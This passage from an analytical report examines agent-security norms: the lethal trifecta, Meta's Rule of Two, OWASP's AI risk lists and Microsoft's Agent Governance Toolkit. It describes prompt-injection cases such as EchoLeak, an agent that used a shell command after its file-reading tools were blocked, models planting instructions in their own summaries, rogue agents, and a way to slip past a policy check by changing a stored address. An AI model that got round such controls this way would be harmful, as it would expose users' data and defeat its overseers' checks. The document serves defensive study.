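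Readers got part of the rule changed within days. Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair of conditions "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the access condition covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Even so, Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk", without the formal procedure that OWASP had needed for its A7 entry.

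### The engineering checklist

Some blog norms respond to unreliable products rather than attacks. Dex Horthy, of the start-up HumanLayer, wrote *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) after trying many frameworks for building agents. Horthy concluded that good agents are mostly ordinary software, with a model making decisions at a few points. Horthy also argued that an agent that is right 90% of the time is no more ready for customers than a web app that crashes on 10% of page loads.

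Several of the twelve factors would limit the damage an agent can do. Under Factor 8, developers should write the loop that runs the agent themselves, so they can interrupt it after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool runs. In HumanLayer's own deployment agent, for example, the model proposes releasing a new version of the software, and ordinary code waits for a person to approve. Under Factor 10, each agent should have a small job of 3 to 10 steps, perhaps 20 at most, because models lose track in longer ones.

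Horthy took the format from *The Twelve-Factor App*, a checklist for web applications that Adam Wiggins, a co-founder of the hosting company Heroku, wrote around 2011. Its factors include listing a program's dependencies explicitly and keeping settings separate from code. Both checklists rest on experience rather than experiments. *The Twelve-Factor App* draws on its contributors' direct work on hundreds of applications and their observation of hundreds of thousands more running on Heroku. Horthy drew on personal projects and conversations with company founders, and repeatedly admitted not knowing the best approach.

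Both lists also suited their authors' businesses. Heroku describes its platform as an implementation of the twelve factors, so using it helped developers follow them. HumanLayer's business fits the factors about pausing an agent and contacting a person, and Horthy joked to readers waiting for the company's pitch that factor 11 was the pitch. Like the early advocates of DevOps, Horthy also presented the ideas at a conference, in the talk *12-Factor Agents* (Horthy, 2025) at the AI Engineer World's Fair.

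None of the twelve factors deals with attackers, so the shop's agent could follow all of them and still meet the three conditions of the trifecta.

### Praise for agents that run without approval

Many developers would rather approve fewer of an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` that lets it run commands without asking. Developers call this YOLO mode, from "you only live once". In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk at a San Francisco meetup in October 2025, Willison (2025) was cheered when he told the audience they should always use it, but not when he then told them they should never use it. He admitted to getting a lot out of the mode. In one case, Claude spent 40 minutes getting an AI model to run on an unfamiliar machine while he had breakfast, and needed only three further prompts from him.

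This enthusiasm is also a norm, with its own standard of competence for developers. Pulumi's *YOLO Mode Is the Right Default* dismisses an agent that asks before every command as "a slow pair programmer". Phoenix, in *YOLO Mode Configuration*, complains that permission prompts destroy concentration, and considers the mode safe when developers combine it with automated tests and version control. These safeguards would help with broken code, but they can't retrieve a password the agent has sent to an attacker.

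Other advocates insist on a sandbox. Pulumi adds in its headline that a laptop is the wrong place for YOLO mode, and McQuaid (2026) considers a good sandbox essential. In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, paulgp argues that whether the mode is acceptable depends entirely on what the agent can reach, and that trust in the model is irrelevant. Willison gave the meetup similar advice, explaining that blocking network access removes the trifecta's third condition but is much harder than restricting files. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Willison, recommends using the setting in a container without internet access. The two norms are compatible when a sandbox removes one of the trifecta's conditions, because the agent can then run unattended.

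Some people skip the sandbox as well. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, admitted to running Claude Code in YOLO mode on a personal computer to avoid pressing Enter every 30 seconds: "I know I shouldn't. I know it's a terrible idea." Finnemore and Sikkink would count this excuse as evidence that the norm exists, even though theahura knowingly breaks it every day.

### Harm with only two conditions

A developer can easily think a restriction has removed one of the conditions when it hasn't. In January 2026, researchers at Prompt Armor found that an attacker could have Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, upload a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. By default, the agent could contact only a short list of websites, which seemed to rule out external communication, but the list included Anthropic's own service.

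An agent that meets only two of the conditions can still do harm, even when they have been counted correctly. One without access to private data can still follow instructions it finds on a web page. A Hacker News commenter on *Living Dangerously with Claude* pointed out that a hijacked coding agent in a sandbox still writes code that someone will later run with network access. The attacker's code could then look for private data outside the sandbox.

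If the shop's agent can read strangers' email and customer records but can't send anything, an attacker's email might still make it tell the worker that Dana Reyes has moved. The worker would then post her parcel to the attacker. OpenAI similarly warns that a prompt injection in a web page or file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong in Lockdown Mode, a setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing requests.

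An agent that can access private data and communicate externally can do harm without any attacker. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change some of a company's live systems. Its developers aim to minimize human involvement, and it complies with the Rule of Two because the company filters out untrustworthy text. If this agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a live database, the filter won't help, and there may be nobody to stop it. Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

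Meta does not mention misaligned agents in that list. A misaligned agent could leak data for its own reasons, so removing untrusted content would not stop it. Removing its access to data or its means of communication would work as long as the agent couldn't get around the restriction, but agents sometimes do. In November 2025, security researchers hid instructions on a web page telling Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to steal passwords. Its settings blocked the file-reading tools from opening the relevant file, so it worked out that it could use a shell command instead.

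Practitioners often set misalignment aside. In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, RK (2026) grants that alignment is a real question but argues that "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." But misalignment and security problems can overlap. OpenAI found that some of its models in training subverted themselves with instructions in the summaries they write when they run out of room for earlier text. Willison reported this under the heading "Self-generated prompt injections", although OpenAI had presented it as misalignment. The models wrote these instructions themselves, so an agent could have this problem even if it never read text from outsiders.

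### Evidence of influence

The vocabulary has spread. *The Economist* mentioned the lethal trifecta twice in one week in September 2025. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), an academic survey, credits Willison with coining the term. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, instead attributes it to Microsoft's analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and widens the third condition to include acting on external services. Pitboss' *The Rule of Two*, part of the documentation for an agent tool, calls Meta's rule "a recognized pattern" and tells users how to apply it.

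The rule's influence on products is harder to trace. Lockdown Mode restricts external communication, as Willison recommends, and he praised it. But OpenAI could have reached the same design without him, since vendors had been fixing these flaws that way since 2023. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, so most users will probably leave it off.

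None of this shows that people now run their agents differently. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". OWASP had ranked it first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. The following month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams breaking AI agents in ten days by exploiting the same flaw. These reports don't show that the rule has failed either, because researchers publish the attacks that work and may be looking harder than before. Measuring the rule's effect would require counting how many agents met all three conditions before June 2025 and how many do now.

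Better models could also make the rule less necessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison hoped the result was right but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted the mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that a project's own instructions told it to use.

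## How industry groups decide which risks to list

Willison could name a danger and revise his rule whenever he chose, but an industry group needs many people to agree on which dangers matter most. Some of them work for companies that sell protection against one of the dangers being considered. OWASP makes two AI risk lists this way. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built around a large language model (LLM), and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents in particular.

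### Volunteers, entry leads and votes

Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, founded the LLM list. OWASP (2024) dates the list's first version to August 2023 and the next full edition, labelled 2025, to November 2024. Work on that edition included a survey of security staff. Wilson said in an interview carried by Malware News that he wanted to hear about emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data". Members also voted, and OWASP announced voting results in its July 2024 newsletter and asked for votes again in October.

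Each entry had a lead from the core team. According to the project's GitHub wiki in September 2024, these leads collected changes from the community, new research and their entry's Slack channel, while other leads developed candidates for new entries. OWASP described the process as brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals.

Anyone can join the OWASP project, which advertises open meetings on its website. Barracuda, a security vendor, also appealed for helpers in *Volunteers needed to help secure AI models* (2024). But an entry lead has more influence than an ordinary voter, because the lead drafts the entry's scope and recommended remedies. The project's leaders also control the number of categories. In 2026 they added none, and put attacks hidden in images or audio under prompt injection. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, they did this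 because thin new categories would have fragmented the list.

Outside critics sometimes make a point before the project adopts it. The 2025 edition had an entry on leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang called the discussion decent but the name confusing, because the real risk was that people believed system prompts were secure. In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and told developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything hidden there.

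### The ten agentic risks

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, announced it in a blog post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which briefly describes each entry and gives an incident for some of them.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident cited | Source of harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak | Attacker |
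| 2. Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q | Attacker or mistaken agent |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | None | Attacker |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP | Attacker |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT | Attacker |
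| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini | Attacker |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None | Attacker |
| 8. Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None | Attacker or mistaken agent |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation wins approval for a harmful act | None | Attacker or mistaken agent, with a careless user |
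| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things and acts on its own | Replit | Misaligned agent |

The first seven entries are mainly about attackers, and only the last describes misalignment. No entry covers an operator who misuses an agent, so the online shop could follow the whole list while its managers sent every customer record to an advertiser.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten "are not theoretical risks", but their post cites an incident for only six. Some of those incidents would also fit another entry. In the GitHub case, which Willison had used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, a stranger planted instructions in a public comment, the agent read them through GitHub's own MCP server, and private data leaked. The post lists it under supply chains, but nobody had tampered with the server, and it could equally have gone under Agent Goal Hijack.

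OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and cited over a year of research, review and refinement. Two of the leaders worked for companies that sold products or services in this area. Keren Katz ran an AI security group at Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, and John Sotiropoulos was head of AI security at Kainos, an IT services company. An expert board then reviewed the draft. Of the eleven reviewers named in the leaders' post, seven worked for companies: two at Microsoft and one each at Amazon, Cisco, Oracle, the consultancy Aquia and the agent-security firm Zenity. Three came from public research bodies, NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The other came from the Institute for Ethical AI.

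Most of these reviewers either work in security or sell security products and services. They are well placed to recognise attacks, but less so to judge what a model may have learned in training. None of the eleven worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The 2026 LLM list and its incident record

For the third edition of the LLM list, in August 2026, OWASP compared its members' judgement with records of past incidents. The project leaders, whom Cyber Security News names as Wilson and Rock Lambros, collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of the incidents, leaving out the other 1,075 (14%). Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to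 consider in its decisions. He said the risks were purely theoretical when the list began.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | How it might affect the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | The agent follows instructions in a stranger's email |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The agent can delete records that it only needs to read |
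| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The shop installs a model that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false text in the agent's reference documents |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A stranger's requests run up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The agent promises a refund that the shop does not offer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A stranger extracts the agent's private instructions |
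| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A document search returns text the user has no right to see |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's website runs code contained in the agent's reply |

The vote carried about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. The leaders said that one year of noisy data should not override practitioners' collective judgement, but should be able to move an entry when the two differ widely.

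The votes and the incident record differed widely on two risks. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) called this the widest gap in the list.

Misinformation comes mostly from mistaken agents. The shop's agent can invent a refund policy, or tell the worker that a parcel has arrived when it hasn't, without anyone attacking the shop. The voters were security practitioners, whose training and budgets are mostly about attackers, so it is not surprising that they ranked misinformation low. Some may also have thought of a wrong answer as something a person reads and can question. Invicti points out that models' answers now go straight into tool calls and production code, where an error can lead directly to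 a wrong action.

However, the incident record may exaggerate the same gap. Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry in one, although nobody is known to have used it maliciously. Harm databases tend to rely on press reports, and journalists can easily find a lawyer who cited an invented case. A combined count therefore measures what people recorded rather than how much harm occurred.

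Excessive agency, the third case, was straightforward because the votes matched the record. An agent has excessive agency when it has more functions, more permissions or more freedom to act alone than its task requires. Respan notes that the entry applies regardless of what caused the model to misbehave. This makes the entry unusually useful, since a limit on deleting records protects the shop from an attacker, a mistaken agent and perhaps a misaligned one.

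Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagreed with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair its own security flaws only if people give it enough agency, and that security teams should improve feedback about failures instead of adding more gates. This approach could work where the first failure does little harm, but it comes too late for Dana Reyes, because a stranger already has her address.

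The leaders' main advice, which Invicti quotes as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", fits the rise of excessive agency. The document then recommends building a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Readers of an earlier edition could still have hoped for a model that resisted manipulation. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's reading of the document, found that the remedies for six of the ten entries amounted to limiting access, checking authority outside the model and treating its output as untrusted.

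Changing the ranks also causes some confusion. A company that wrote "LLM06" in a security questionnaire in 2025 meant excessive agency, but the same label now means unbounded consumption. When Eric checked on 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

### How the weights settle a disagreement

Accounts of the 2026 edition give the weights but no formula, so the scores below are invented and show only how such a system could work. Each risk has a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents, and the combined score is

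combined = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Excessive agency | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Improper output handling | 40 | 25 | 36.25 |

Prompt injection stays first because of its votes, although its incident score is close to zero. Misinformation moves above improper output handling, which had more votes, but remains far from the top. With equal weights, sensitive information disclosure would lead with 75, followed by excessive agency with 70 and misinformation with 60, and prompt injection would fall to fourth with 55.

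Averaging positions instead of scores would have given a different result, even with OWASP's weights. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so its average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both, would average 2 and take first place. Since prompt injection stayed on top, OWASP must have accounted for the size of its lead in the vote or adjusted the result in some other way. Invicti believes it stayed there mainly because of what the leaders call a "defense effect". If so, the top ranking depends on an explanation that nobody has tested.

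### Why so few prompt injections appear in the record

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes this explanation for the low number of recorded incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is possible. If so, the low number would be a poor reason to relax those defenses.

But it is hard to reconcile with what OWASP's own people say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Two months before the list came out, Poireault reported that Ariel Fogel had described the problem as unresolved, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences in experiments. If filters fail this often, they probably aren't what keeps incidents out of the record. Containment might be, in which case only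 the defences outside the model are working. If an injected instruction fools the shop's agent but the agent has no tool for sending data out, there is nothing to report.

A competing explanation is that practitioners overrate the risk of prompt injection. It is the best-known danger specific to language models, researchers demonstrate it often, and a demonstration is easier to remember than a statistic. Criminals may have found that stolen passwords and ordinary fraud pay better. If this explanation is right, voters are ranking attacks by how easily they can work when they should be ranking them by how often anyone tries them.

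Two other explanations don't assume that defences worked or that voters judged badly. First, Wilson's 2024 survey deliberately asked for risks that the data did not yet show, so voters may be forecasting, and a forecast can be right before the incidents arrive. Second, the totals depend on how people classify incidents. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that separates the routes by which attackers get in from the conditions that amplify an attack and the harm that results. Prompt injection is a route in, but victims usually notice and report the harm, such as leaked data. If the classifiers assigned one category to each incident, a theft like EchoLeak could count as sensitive information disclosure and add nothing to the total for prompt injection. The GitHub case shows how much the choice of category can affect the totals.

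Public incident data can't decide between these readings, because nobody knows how many attacks people attempted. Several other kinds of data would help:

- Companies could publish the number of injection attempts they see, with the number that changed an agent's behaviour and the number that caused harm. Many attempts and little harm would support OWASP. Few attempts would support the view that practitioners overrate the risk.
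- Researchers could run decoy agents with no defences and with fake customer records, in ordinary-looking shops, and wait. If the defence effect is real, attackers should rob the decoys often. If the decoys sat untouched for a year, defences could not be the reason for the low count.
- Auditors could take a sample of companies' internal logs and look for successful injections that never reached a public database.
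- OWASP could let outsiders classify the 6,639 incidents again by cause as well as by harm, and see whether prompt injection rises.

The decoys would be the best test, since they remove the defences and leave everything else much the same. They would still miss attackers who choose their victims carefully.

Some of the raw material for the last item already exists in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a searchable public dataset whose maintainers map each incident to both OWASP lists. New legal duties may add less than hoped. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Europe's newest reporting rules, which took effect in September 2026, are meant for other problems. They require manufacturers to tell the authorities about exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. An agent that sends the wrong customer's address by mistake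 may involve neither.

Until such data exist, a low count is weak evidence in either direction. The defence effect is also risky to rely on, because someone could use it to excuse a low count for any danger that practitioners fear. Security vendors have a further reason to favour it, since they can cite the absence of attacks as proof that the spending worked.

### MAESTRO and the Coalition for Secure AI

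Two other industry groups have published guidance on agents without ranking the risks. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit with corporate members, best known for its guidance on cloud computing. In February 2025 it published MAESTRO, Ken Huang's threat-modelling method for agents. Huang runs the firm DistributedApps.ai and leads volunteer groups at the Alliance. The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the AI labs absent from OWASP's named reviewers are represented in it.

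MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, the data, the software framework that runs the agent, the computers it runs on, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. A team describes its own system, lists the threats to each layer, and looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. It rates each threat by likelihood and impact before choosing defences. The shop might find that someone could plant false notes in the customer database (the data layer), make the agent send a parcel to the wrong address, and alter the logs (the monitoring layer) to hide it. A top-ten list names each of these dangers separately but doesn't show how they connect in a team's own system.

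MAESTRO mostly assumes an attacker who corrupts one of its layers. It does mention agents with misaligned goals, but in its example the goals come from someone poisoning the agent's data. An agent that learned the wrong goals during ordinary training, without an attacker, is much harder to fit into the scheme.

The Coalition published its principles for agents in July 2025. They require an agentic system to be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. In practice, "bounded" means that an agent has only the permissions its purpose requires, and "verifiable" includes detailed records of what it does. Such principles do not depend on a particular adversary. A limit on permissions, like the entry on excessive agency, applies whether the agent has been tricked, has made a mistake or has aims of its own. But the principles are vague. The shop's managers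 could agree with all of them and still not know what to fix first, and developers have ignored manifestos before, including the Rugged campaign's.

| | OWASP lists | MAESTRO | Coalition's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, many from security vendors | One main author, with the Alliance's volunteers | Member companies, including AI labs |
| Method | Vote and review, plus incidents for the 2026 LLM list | Analysis of one system, layer by layer | Agreement among members |
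| Assumed adversary | Mainly an outside attacker | Mainly an attacker on some layer | None in particular |

The groups agree on a good deal, especially on limiting what agents can reach, but their agreement would count for more if the groups were independent. Huang also contributed to OWASP's agentic list, and OWASP's guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO's layers. Matt Saner of Amazon, whom Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as a leader of the Coalition, sat on OWASP's review board. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the same people bringing their views to several groups, much as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a profession.

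### Sponsors and members with products to sell

OWASP opened a sponsorship programme for its LLM project alongside the 2025 edition. In September 2026, it named F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors (OWASP, 2026). All four sell security products. The same announcement included an expanded directory of AI security products, so the project that ranks the risks also helps customers find products that address them. OWASP also reported more than 30,000 project members, based on a count of people on LinkedIn.

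Vendors use the lists openly in their marketing. Nineteen endorsements accompanied the 2025 announcement, and only NIST's came from a government agency. Human wrote that "These are the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for" and then named its product. Lasso Security used its statement to promote "runtime-intent security solutions". Zenity has more ties to the lists than most vendors. Its co-founder Michael Bargury reviewed the agentic list and praised the 2026 LLM list for moving excessive agency to third place. He concluded from the new ranking that companies must contain what a fooled agent can reach, and Zenity sells ways to do that. The company also began the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP accepted in 2026.

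None of this shows that a sponsor bought an entry. In the dispute over A7, critics could match one new entry to one company's product, but the interests here are more general. Almost every category on the two AI lists benefits some vendor, and most vendors gain when customers take agent security seriously. The likelier bias is towards dangers that a product can address. A company can sell a filter for injected text or a gateway that checks permissions. It is harder to make money from a customer's decision not to use an agent at all, and no sponsor has an interest in arguing for that decision.

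Industry groups have good reason to let vendors take part. Vendors see attacks that their customers never publish, and their researchers find many of the flaws. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security start-up, found EchoLeak, the example for the first agentic entry. Employers also pay the people who write the lists, and a volunteer with no employer in the field would seldom have the time or access to do it. Large suppliers can put the advice where developers will see it. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, products from Amazon and Microsoft already refer to the project's earlier catalogue of agent threats or build it in. Outsiders with no commercial stake might write a less biased list, but they would probably know less and reach fewer people.

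OWASP could easily reduce the suspicion of commercial bias by publishing its vote results broken down by voters' type of employer. If people at security vendors rank the risks in much the same order as people at companies that only run agents, commercial interest can't be distorting the result by much. If only people at vendors rank prompt injection first, readers should know that too.

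## How vendor toolkits turn risk lists into code

OWASP's lists describe what can go wrong with an agent, but someone still has to write the code that prevents it. On 2 April 2026, four months after OWASP published its agentic list, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software meant to prevent these problems by checking an agent's actions while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* called it the first toolkit to address all ten agentic risks.

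### What the toolkit contains

Imran Siddique, the Microsoft engineering manager who created the toolkit, borrowed most of its design from older fields. Agents reminded his team of untrusted programs sharing one computer, a problem operating systems dealt with decades ago.

The toolkit's central part is a policy engine called Agent OS, which checks each action before the agent takes it. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library such as LangChain or CrewAI that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Most frameworks let outside code run at set moments, such as just before a tool call. The toolkit attaches its check there, so a developer can add it without rewriting the agent. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives a sample policy that limits an agent to reading data and making 100 calls a minute, and requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes.

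Other parts deal with identity. Each agent gets a cryptographic key for signing its messages, and its record can name a human sponsor. An agent that hands work to another can pass on only permissions it already has.

Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls over time unless the agent keeps earning good marks. The score determines the agent's privilege ring, an idea taken from processors, which use rings to reserve their most powerful instructions for the core of the operating system.

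| Ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Anything, including changing policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use ordinary tools within its assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, in a sandbox |

New agents start in ring 3. With these settings, the online shop's support agent would need a score of 400 before it could send an email. An agent that behaved well for long enough could also gain the power to change policies, which seems a strange reward, particularly if the agent might be misaligned. Companies can change the number of rings and the scores required.

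Finally, a kill switch lets an operator stop an agent in an emergency, and a circuit breaker cuts one off after repeated failures.

### One email, from request to log

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, a common format for the toolkit's rules. It defines eight points at which software can check an agent: when a session starts, when input arrives, before and after the model runs, before and after a tool runs, before the final output, and when the session ends. The host, the program that runs the agent's loop, calls the policy engine at the points the developer has chosen.

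In the post introducing the specification, Microsoft uses the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A single rule, attached to the point before a tool call, denies every external recipient. The shop couldn't use that rule, because all its customers are outside the company. Its rule has to take account of whose data the agent has read. Microsoft's example uses a policy language called Rego, but in plain words the shop's policy might be:

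```
Before the agent calls send_email:

  It has read no customer's record           -> ALLOW
  It has read one customer's record, and the
    recipient is that customer's address     -> ALLOW
  It has read several customers' records     -> ESCALATE to a person
  Anything else                              -> DENY
```

Suppose a stranger's email has tricked the agent into looking up Dana Reyes and putting her details in its reply.

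1. The model produces a call to `send_email`, with the stranger's address as the recipient and Dana's address and order history in the message.
2. The host holds the call and builds a snapshot, a structured record of the situation. The engine remembers nothing between checks, so the host has to include everything the rule needs. Here that means the recipient, the records the agent has read and Dana's email address on file.
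3. The engine applies the policy. The agent has read one record and the recipient doesn't match it, so the verdict is deny.
4. The host blocks the call, and the mail server never receives the message.
5. The engine produces a log entry with the decision, a short reason code and the name of the policy.

According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the log entry leaves out the tool's inputs by default. This keeps personal data out of the logs. However, the shop's staff could see that a rule had blocked an email but not where it was going, so they would have to record the recipient somewhere else.

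The rule works however the attacker words the email. It would also catch an honest mix-up between two customers called Dana Reyes, since the recipient wouldn't match the record. But the rule depends on an accurate snapshot. If the host doesn't count records that the agent finds through a search tool, the engine will treat the agent as having read none and allow the email.

The attacker could also get around it by first having the agent change Dana's email address on file to the attacker's, so that the recipient would match. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the general weakness: the toolkit does not recognize when a series of individually permitted actions does harm in combination. Its example is an agent that may read a database and post to Slack, and so can post the customer list in a public channel. The Agent Control Specification helps somewhat, because the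 host can include earlier calls and labels such as "confidential" in the snapshot. Someone at the shop still has to think of the address change and write a rule for it.

### What "all ten" can mean

Microsoft's launch post matched each OWASP risk to a part of the toolkit. The project's documentation contains a second mapping, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which Microsoft calls an internal self-assessment and not an audit. The two mappings often differ.

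| OWASP risk | Launch post | Self-assessment | Coverage, by Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Classifier that judges intent | Text patterns that block known phrases | Full |
| 2. Tool misuse | Tool sandboxing and an MCP gateway | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | Full |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Cryptographic identity and trust scores | Removal of personal data, access by role | Full |
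| 4. Supply chain | Signed plug-ins | Fixed list of permitted tools | Partial |
| 5. Code execution | Rings with resource limits | Reviewer that flags dangerous code | Full |
| 6. Memory poisoning | Majority vote among models | Log that reveals tampering | Partial |
| 7. Communication between agents | Encrypted protocol | Identity check before a handoff | Full |
| 8. Cascading failures | Circuit breakers and reliability targets | Circuit breakers and rate limits | Full |
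| 9. Human trust in agents | Approval by several people | Log that reviewers can check | Partial |
| 10. Rogue agents | Rings, falling trust and a kill switch | Monitor that quarantines unusual agents | Full |

The toolkit fully covers seven of OWASP's original ten risks and partially covers the other three. The self-assessment reports eight of eleven because it adds another risk, Agent Untraceability.

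Some of the differences are hard to reconcile. The launch post lists approval workflows as a control for the ninth risk, and mosiddi's sample policy requires two approvals, but according to the self-assessment, the toolkit has no built-in approval workflow. The two mappings may describe different packages or versions. A company that plans to rely on approvals should test them first.

The "full" rating for goal hijack is the most doubtful. The toolkit compares incoming messages with a list of text patterns and blocks those that match. A pattern might catch "ignore your previous instructions", but it would miss a stranger's polite request that the agent include Dana Reyes's order history "for our records". Microsoft says in its list of limitations that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions arrive in an email or document that the agent reads.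 EchoLeak, OWASP's example of a goal hijack, was an indirect prompt injection.

"Covers all ten" seems to mean that the toolkit has at least one component relevant to each risk. A buyer might reasonably take it to mean that the toolkit stops most attacks in each category, which Microsoft has not shown. Developers can still use the mapping as a checklist to see where to start and what is missing. For supply-chain risks, for example, Microsoft tells users to add a separate dependency scanner.

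### Fixed rules and model judgements

Microsoft describes the toolkit's enforcement as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same decision. That is true of the rule about Dana's email, but it is less informative about the classifier in the launch post, which tries to recognise dangerous goals however someone phrases them. mosiddi lists labels such as `DATA_EXFILTRATION` that the classifier can give an action. The engine then blocks the action, asks a person or lowers the agent's trust score. Even if the engine responds to each label consistently, the classifier may have chosen the wrong one.

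The Agent Control Specification has the same division. Developers can attach classifiers or a second language model as a judge, and the policy can use their results. Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same snapshot only if these classifiers and judges also return the same results. An attacker who fools the classifier will change the verdict without breaking that promise, so Willison's objection to filters still applies.

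The majority vote used against memory poisoning also depends on models' judgement. A majority of several models is less likely to be wrong than a single model, but a false address planted in the shop's database could look equally plausible to all of them.

Fixed rules have a weakness too, because they cover only what someone wrote down. The shop's rule can check a recipient against a record, but it can't check whether a promised refund exists. It would be sensible to let fixed rules decide what an agent may do and to use classifiers only as an extra reason to refuse, because an attacker could get an action approved by fooling a classifier that has the power to approve it.

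Another advantage of controls in the platform around a model is that they can survive if someone retrains the model and removes the safeguards inside it, as Ansari found.

### Speed figures and the missing tests

The number Microsoft features most prominently is that its policy engine decides in less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99 of 100 cases. That is the whole delay for a single agent running in one program, but messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of identity checks and the network. Both delays are short compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so developers can't easily object that the checks are too slow, but the speed figure is no evidence that the checks stop attacks.

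According to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the project's introductory file reports that agents restrained only by prompt instructions violated policy in 26.67% of the project's own attack tests, compared with 0.00% when the toolkit enforced the policy. The first percentage would fit 4 violations in 15 attempts, or 8 in 30, so the test may have been small. If a violation means a call that the written rules forbid, an engine that blocks every such call will score zero even if the rules allow harmful calls, such as one that changes Dana's address on file.

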